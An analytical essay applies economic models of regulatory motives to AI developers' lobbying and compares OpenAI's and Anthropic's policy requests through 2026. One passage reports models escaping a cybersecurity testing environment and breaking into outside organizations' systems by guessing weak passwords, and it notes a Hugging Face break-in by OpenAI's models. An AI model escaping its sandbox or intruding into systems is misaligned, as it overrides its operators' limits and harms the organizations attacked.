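Lobbying reports and campaign donations show how much developers care about AI policy, but not why they take a position. A developer that endorses a safety bill may expect the bill to hurt a competitor, may already do what it requires, or may want a limit that would put it at a disadvantage if it adopted the limit alone. The motive matters to legislators because it affects how long the support will last and how strict a bill the developer will accept.

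At least seven explanations are plausible, and each could turn out to be wrong:

| Explanation | Why the company would ask for a rule | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule costs rivals more | It gains when competitors' costs rise | Support for a rule that costs it as much as its rivals |
| It already complies | The rule adds little work and stops others from doing less | Support for a rule that would change its practices a lot |
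| It fears something stricter | A mild rule reduces the demand for a severe one | Support that continues after the threat has gone |
| It can't afford restraint alone | A law holds competitors to the same limit | Opposition to penalties or inspections strong enough to work |
| The political climate rewards it | Officials and voters welcome the request | Support under a hostile government |
| A capability jump or an incident changed minds | Its leaders now think the danger is greater | A change that began before the event |
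| The venue is public | Support improves its reputation | Equally strong requests in private |

Several of these explanations can be true of one company at once. Economists and political scientists have studied most of them in other industries, and their models help identify what evidence would distinguish them.

### Rules that cost rivals more

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) gives the standard account. It shows that a dominant firm can profit by making its competitors' production more expensive, even if none of them leaves the market. One of its examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

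When a rule raises the cost of each extra unit that smaller competitors produce (their marginal cost), they supply less and the market price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. With its output unchanged, the price increase is:

price increase = rivals' marginal cost increase ÷ [1 + D ÷ ((1 − s) × R)]

Here s is the dominant firm's market share, D measures how strongly buyers react to a higher price, and R measures how strongly rivals' supply responds to price. If s is 60%, D is 1 and R is 2.5, the price rises by half of the rivals' cost increase, so a rule that adds $4 to rivals' cost per unit raises the price by $2. The dominant firm then earns $1 more per unit if the rule adds $1 to its own cost per unit, and $1 less if the rule adds $3.

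Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, applied this theory to government rules and found that a rule helps a company mainly when it raises rivals' marginal costs, because those determine the price. This makes it harder for the theory to explain support for AI safety laws. Writing a safety framework or paying for a yearly audit costs about the same whether a developer has a million users or a billion, so it should have little effect on prices among established developers. Such fixed costs can discourage newcomers, but California's revenue threshold exempts most newcomers from the main duties. A legal duty to monitor models, which OpenAI requested in September 2026, fits the theory better because monitoring takes more computing power the more a model runs.

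Salop and colleagues also pointed out that a rule can benefit both the public and a group of producers. Showing that a developer would profit from a safety law therefore does not show that the law is bad. They suggested ruling out the motive of raising rivals' costs when a rule could not plausibly have that effect, though this would not show that the rule serves the public.

#### Companies that backed climate laws

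Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, used a similar model to explain why some companies support climate laws that raise their own costs. Two firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to produce. A firm's profit is:

profit = (market size + rival's added cost − 2 × own added cost)² ÷ 9

With a market size of 30, the results are:

| Own added cost | Rival's added cost | Own profit | Rival's profit |
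|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 93 | 75 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 64 |
| 2 | 7 | 121 | 36 |

The firm gains only if the rule costs its rival more than twice as much as it costs the firm. A smaller difference wouldn't make up for the firm's own added cost.

A developer is less likely to support a law that doesn't cover all its competitors. In Kennard's extended model, a domestic firm gains only if the law adds, on average, more than N ÷ (M − 1) times as much to its domestic rivals' costs as to its own, where N is the number of firms in the market and M is the number of domestic ones. In a market of five American developers, the multiple is 1.25. If three foreign developers outside the law also compete there, it rises to 2. A developer that wanted a safety law for competitive reasons would therefore have another reason to ask for chip controls or other measures against foreign rivals.

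Kennard tested the idea on the cap-and-trade bill that the US House passed in 2009. She counted a company as a supporter if it reported lobbying on the bill and also backed it publicly. Companies were more likely to support the bill if their competitors operated in coal-dependent areas. When the competitors' exposure was one standard deviation higher, the probability of support was about 70% higher than usual. The company's own exposure had no clear effect. These are correlations, but they fit the theory well.

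Companies can also discover such an advantage by accident. Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest utility, opposed a renewable energy standard that voters approved in 2004. It then found that the standard burdened competitors with older gas plants much more heavily, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter one.

### Restraint that heads off a law

A company may also restrain itself to keep legislators from regulating it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this as a three-stage game. Companies decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily, consumers decide whether to organize and lobby for a stricter limit, and then the companies produce and sell.

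Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 4, leaving a net gain of 6. If companies voluntarily take measures worth 7, the public does better by not campaigning, and the companies avoid the rest of the law. If the campaign cost more than 10, nobody would start one, so the companies would have no need to offer anything. If it cost almost nothing, the companies would have to voluntarily do nearly everything the law would require to prevent a campaign, and they might prefer to fight the law instead.

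Companies also have a free-rider problem, because even those that did nothing benefit when the threat of a law recedes. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies acting together can therefore prevent a law in more situations than companies acting separately.

They also found that, under certain conditions, consumers are better off when companies head off a law this way, since consumers could still have chosen to fight for it. This result assumes that a company can't take back its voluntary cuts, as when it builds them into its machinery. That assumption does not fit AI well. An AI developer can rewrite its safety framework, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A public that had stopped campaigning because of such a promise would have to start again.

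The evidence came from 17 toxic chemicals whose release was not regulated in the United States. Total releases fell 40% from 1987 to 1992. Releases relative to industrial output were lower in states with higher estimated membership in conservation groups, which the researchers used as a stand-in for the threat of regulation.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) describes experiments in which voters, environmental activists and government officials were told about companies' voluntary environmental programs. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter laws, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

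A developer hoping to avoid a law therefore has a reason to recruit its competitors. That has been hard in AI. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and xAI signed only one chapter. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed new voluntary standards with other laboratories, "with or without government support." Lehane wrote that these would supplement mandatory federal rules, not replace them. But the experiments suggest that a scheme that included nearly every developer could weaken the demand for a law even if its founders didn't intend it to. Such a scheme might also just postpone a law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which presents a later economic model, found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

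The same reasoning applies to weak laws. A developer might support a disclosure bill to reduce interest in licensing, or a mild federal law that stops states from passing stricter ones.

### Limits that no developer can afford alone

Developers often say that they would slow down if their competitors did too. Game theory shows how a purely self-interested company could mean this. Suppose developers A and B each have a new model and can either wait for full safety tests or race to release it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

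| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| A races | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing. A gets 10 instead of 8 if B doesn't race, and 4 instead of 2 if B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 4, although each would have got 8 if neither had raced.

If a law fined each developer 3 for racing, racing would be worth 7 against a developer that waits and 1 against one that races. Waiting would be better in both cases, so both would wait and get 8 instead of 4. Each developer would therefore gain from a law that could punish it. But if the law covered only A, B would still race, and A's payoff would fall from 4 to 2. A developer with this motive would want the law to cover its competitors too.

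The developer would also want the law to deter violations. In this example, that takes a fine of more than 2, or more than 4 if inspectors catch only half of the violations. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is probably far too small to deter a large developer that sees a chance to take the lead.

The result depends on the payoffs. If racing against a developer that waits were worth only 7 instead of 10, each developer would prefer to wait if it trusted the other to wait too. Inspections without fines might then be enough, and a voluntary pact with outside verification, of the kind state legislators proposed in September, could hold.

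*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyzes a different pair, the creator of a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it. A weak safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe. Suitable standards for both let each rely on the other, and can improve both safety and performance. The two companies are partners in a supply chain, so the analysis is weak evidence about rivals racing each other. But it is a reason for caution about Google's request that governments regulate uses of AI instead of models.

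A developer that wants everyone to slow down and one that wants to take market share from its rivals would both want a rule to cover their competitors, so the two motives are easy to confuse. Only the first developer could gain from a rule that burdens it as much as its rivals.

### Political climate and public attention

A company's requests can also change without any change in what it wants. In Kennard's model, the policymaker has a preferred level of regulation. As that level falls toward zero, a company that would benefit from regulation spends less on lobbying for it, and eventually nothing, while its opponent keeps spending in case the policymaker wavers. Her example is George W. Bush's administration, when oil companies lobbied hard against the Kyoto climate treaty and there was no sign of much lobbying for it. A company's silence under a government hostile to regulation is therefore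 weak evidence that the company opposes a rule.

The Trump administration's position on AI rules has changed quickly. In late 2025, *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, described an administration trying to minimize as many AI regulations as it could. By the following spring, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, its dismissal of safety concerns had turned into "something that resembles a mild panic," and a federal office would review new models.

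Public attention matters too. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business has the most influence on technical issues that voters ignore, and loses much of its advantage once an issue gets public attention. If he is right, developers have more reason to support safety rules in a speech than in a discussion of how to define an auditor.

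### What researchers have found about AI companies

The broadest study of the industry's influence is by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024, and approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Their subject was regulatory capture, in which industry influence leads to policy that puts private interests ahead of the public's. These were the channels of influence that experts named most often:

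| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Promoting a company's own safety framework as the model for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to well-known executives |
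| Media capture | 7 | Influencing coverage that policymakers read |

The counts reflect what came to experts' minds, not how well each channel works. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy, and they worried more about weak or absent rules than about excessive ones.

Wei and colleagues also asked why companies sometimes request regulation, and the answers match several explanations above. One expert thought some companies sincerely put public safety first. A former congressional staffer suspected that large companies wanted to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. Another expert said companies may support a rule when a rival is doing something unpopular.

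Only three interviews covered the use of AI policy against competitors, and two of those experts were doubtful. One said that barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs," since few companies can afford one anyway. The other said that developers had not yet found a successful business to protect. That second reason is weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic have large revenues.

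#### Safety science as an argument for waiting

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that safety work itself can help companies avoid regulation. It describes a kind of loop in which a company presents its model evaluations as rigorous enough to support a voluntary safety framework, but says the science of evaluation is too young for binding rules. Companies then help pay for more research at universities and government institutes, which makes the voluntary system look more credible and gives everyone a reason to keep putting off binding rules.

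In 2023, OpenAI called for government to help "nascent" evaluation practices mature. In its 2024 letter on California's SB 1047, Anthropic called the immaturity of the field "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." A similar argument has been made about open-source models, which Google wanted to keep outside the EU AI Act and which later received a partial exemption.

Two replies weaken Yew and Judge's argument, though they did not claim that safety techniques fail or that companies are insincere. First, the field really was immature, and Anthropic also asked in its letter for a publication duty and shared liability, so it was arguing for a different kind of law and not only for delay. Second, voluntary frameworks did not prevent legislation. California, New York and Illinois used them as the basis for binding laws. Those laws may be weaker than they would otherwise have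 been, but as Tran and colleagues noted, the fact that a rule matches a company's wishes does not by itself prove capture.

The argument is stronger where a company doesn't say when the waiting should end, because a developer that honestly thinks it is too early for a rule could state what would change its mind. OpenAI's blueprint set no date for federal testing to begin, and Anthropic's 2025 letter to the White House did not say how much evidence would justify required testing.

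### Three comparisons

The evidence on developers allows three rough tests, each of which holds some things constant:

| Comparison | Roughly constant | What it can help separate | Usable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company over time | The company | Causes that came before a change from those that came after | Two companies |
| Several companies on one bill | The text, the date and the politics | Costs, existing practices and beliefs | 13 stated positions on six state measures |
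| One company's public and private texts | The company and, ideally, the date | Concern for reputation from everything else | One close pair and one loose one |

#### OpenAI and Anthropic over time

OpenAI's requests changed a great deal between March 2025 and September 2026, and the dates rule out some causes.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI asked for |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The White House sought ideas for its AI plan | A voluntary partnership and protection from state laws |
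| Spring 2026 | The administration grew more worried about AI | – |
| May 2026 | The Illinois House passed SB 315 | Passage of SB 315, with its yearly audits |
| June 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic said they had filed confidentially to go public | A binding federal law, in its blueprint |
| July 21, 2026 | OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in | – |
| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest cyber risk level | – |
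| September 9, 2026 | California's legislature had passed several AI bills | Monitoring and notice duties, and four California bills |
| November 16, 2026 | California sued OpenAI | – |

OpenAI's Lehane wrote that the company had not previously endorsed some of the four California bills but had reconsidered because of a "recent jump in capabilities." He did not say which bills. This explanation is plausible, given Astra's hacking abilities. But three of the four bills put their main duties on others, and the legislature had already passed all four, so OpenAI risked little by reconsidering then.

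The break-in at Hugging Face can't have started the shift, because OpenAI had already endorsed SB 315 and published its blueprint. But the break-in probably affected the September requests, because the new notice duty covered exactly what OpenAI's own models had done, and the June blueprint had left such incidents out.

Anthropic made a similar disclosure nine days after OpenAI's. CFO Dive reported that the company had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had reached the internet from an outside firm's testing environment and broken into the systems of three organizations. The models had used simple methods, such as guessing weak passwords. Trahan responded that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system" and called on Congress to hold hearings on AI safety and advance the FRONTIER Act, which she and colleagues had introduced the week before.

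Anthropic's next proposal after these incidents, a private draft of September 29, was weaker in several places than its June framework. This suggests that an incident alone doesn't predict what a company will ask for, although the comparison with OpenAI is imperfect because OpenAI's incident received more attention and its September requests were public.

California's lawsuit came too late to explain any of these requests. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleged that OpenAI had endangered the public by building AI without safeguards. OpenAI may have expected legal trouble earlier, which would have given it a reason to support regulation, since a clear legal standard would help it show that it had taken enough care. If liability is now a strong motive, OpenAI will probably start asking for protection from lawsuits in return for following federal rules. A request for broad protection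 would be a noticeable change from June, when it opposed "blanket" protections.

Too many other things happened in the first half of 2026 for dates alone to settle the matter. The administration became more worried, models became more capable, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI was also already complying with California's SB 53, so similar laws in other states would have required little more of it, and it may have found the first one tolerable, as Xcel did. Vormedal and Meckling (2023) argued in *How foes become allies* that businesses can move from opposing regulation to supporting it over several rounds of policymaking. OpenAI's record fits that pattern, but it also fits most of the other explanations.

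Anthropic's federal requests followed the political climate fairly closely. The share of its requests that would bind Anthropic itself fell sharply between 2023 and 2025, and the company returned to detailed binding proposals in June 2026. However, it endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, when the federal government was still hostile to AI rules. Political climate can explain that endorsement only if the relevant climate is the one in the legislature considering the bill, which was much friendlier in California.

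#### Several companies, one bill

Politics and the general state of AI can't easily explain why companies respond differently to the same bill at the same time. When SB 53 was before California's legislature, Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI took no public position.

Existing practice does not explain that split, because OpenAI and Google also had safety frameworks and the bill would have required little new work from them either. For the same reason, higher costs for rivals are not a convincing explanation for Anthropic's support. xAI later complied by publishing a brief, general framework, and nothing suggests a cost gap as large as the one in Kennard's model.

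The desire for a common limit fits better, because Anthropic said the law would protect careful developers from competitive pressure. But by that point legislators had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company that mainly wanted to stop its rivals from racing should have regretted that change most.

Existing practice is more useful for explaining which rules companies resist. In Massachusetts, OpenAI accepted compliance audits, which it already faced in Illinois, but opposed outside evaluations of model risk, which would have been new. Anthropic, which had already let outsiders review some of its risk reports, supported both requirements. This explanation fits OpenAI's earlier positions less well. OpenAI stayed silent on SB 53 but endorsed SB 315 eight months later, even though SB 315 demanded more of it, so something besides the burden must have changed.

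Elon Musk's support for SB 1047 in 2024 is another poor fit, because xAI had not yet published a safety framework like the one the bill required. He may have believed what he had long said about the dangers of AI, or he may have hoped the bill would slow competitors that were further ahead.

Across the six state measures, the five developers took 13 public positions in their own names (or, for xAI, in Musk's) before the final vote. Only six supported a new duty on developers, counting Anthropic's cautious letter on SB 1047, and Anthropic took four of those six. Almost anything that distinguishes Anthropic from the other developers could explain this pattern equally well, including its founders' beliefs, the trust that helps govern it, and its decision not to release its models for download. Six cases of support are too few for any statistical test to distinguish between seven explanations.

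#### Public and private texts

If developers support rules partly to look good, they should ask for less when they expect the request to stay private. Wei and colleagues wrote that many companies that back regulation in public are much less supportive in private. They based this on press reports rather than their interviews. One of the reports, by Perrigo, revealed a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in 2022. The contrast between that paper and OpenAI's later public statements should count as one case, however many writers cite it.

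The OpenAI case is also inconclusive, because the company could have changed its mind. In September 2022, it asked for four changes that would lighten its duties. In May 2023, it called for licensing. ChatGPT was released between the two requests.

Anthropic's two federal texts, a public framework and a confidential draft bill, are a closer match because they are only about four months apart. The company's costs and beliefs are unlikely to have changed much between them, yet the draft left out the standards for evaluators and made it harder for the government to stop a model. After Politico published the draft, Anthropic offered to revise its wording on state laws. Both changes are in the direction Culpepper's theory would suggest.

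The cuts may also have an innocent explanation. A framework can describe an ideal law, but a bill needs votes, so a lobbyist expecting resistance might cut provisions the company sincerely wanted. Anthropic gave a similar explanation in part of its reply to critics. To tell the two explanations apart, an outsider would need to know whether any congressional office had asked for weaker terms before Anthropic wrote them.

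The known cases probably exaggerate the gap between public and private requests, because leaked documents are less likely to be reported when they match a company's public position. In Colorado's lobbying register, which did not have to be leaked, the developers' declared positions did not contradict their public ones. A fairer test would be to collect everything that developers sent to one legislature about one bill and apply the same codes to all of it.
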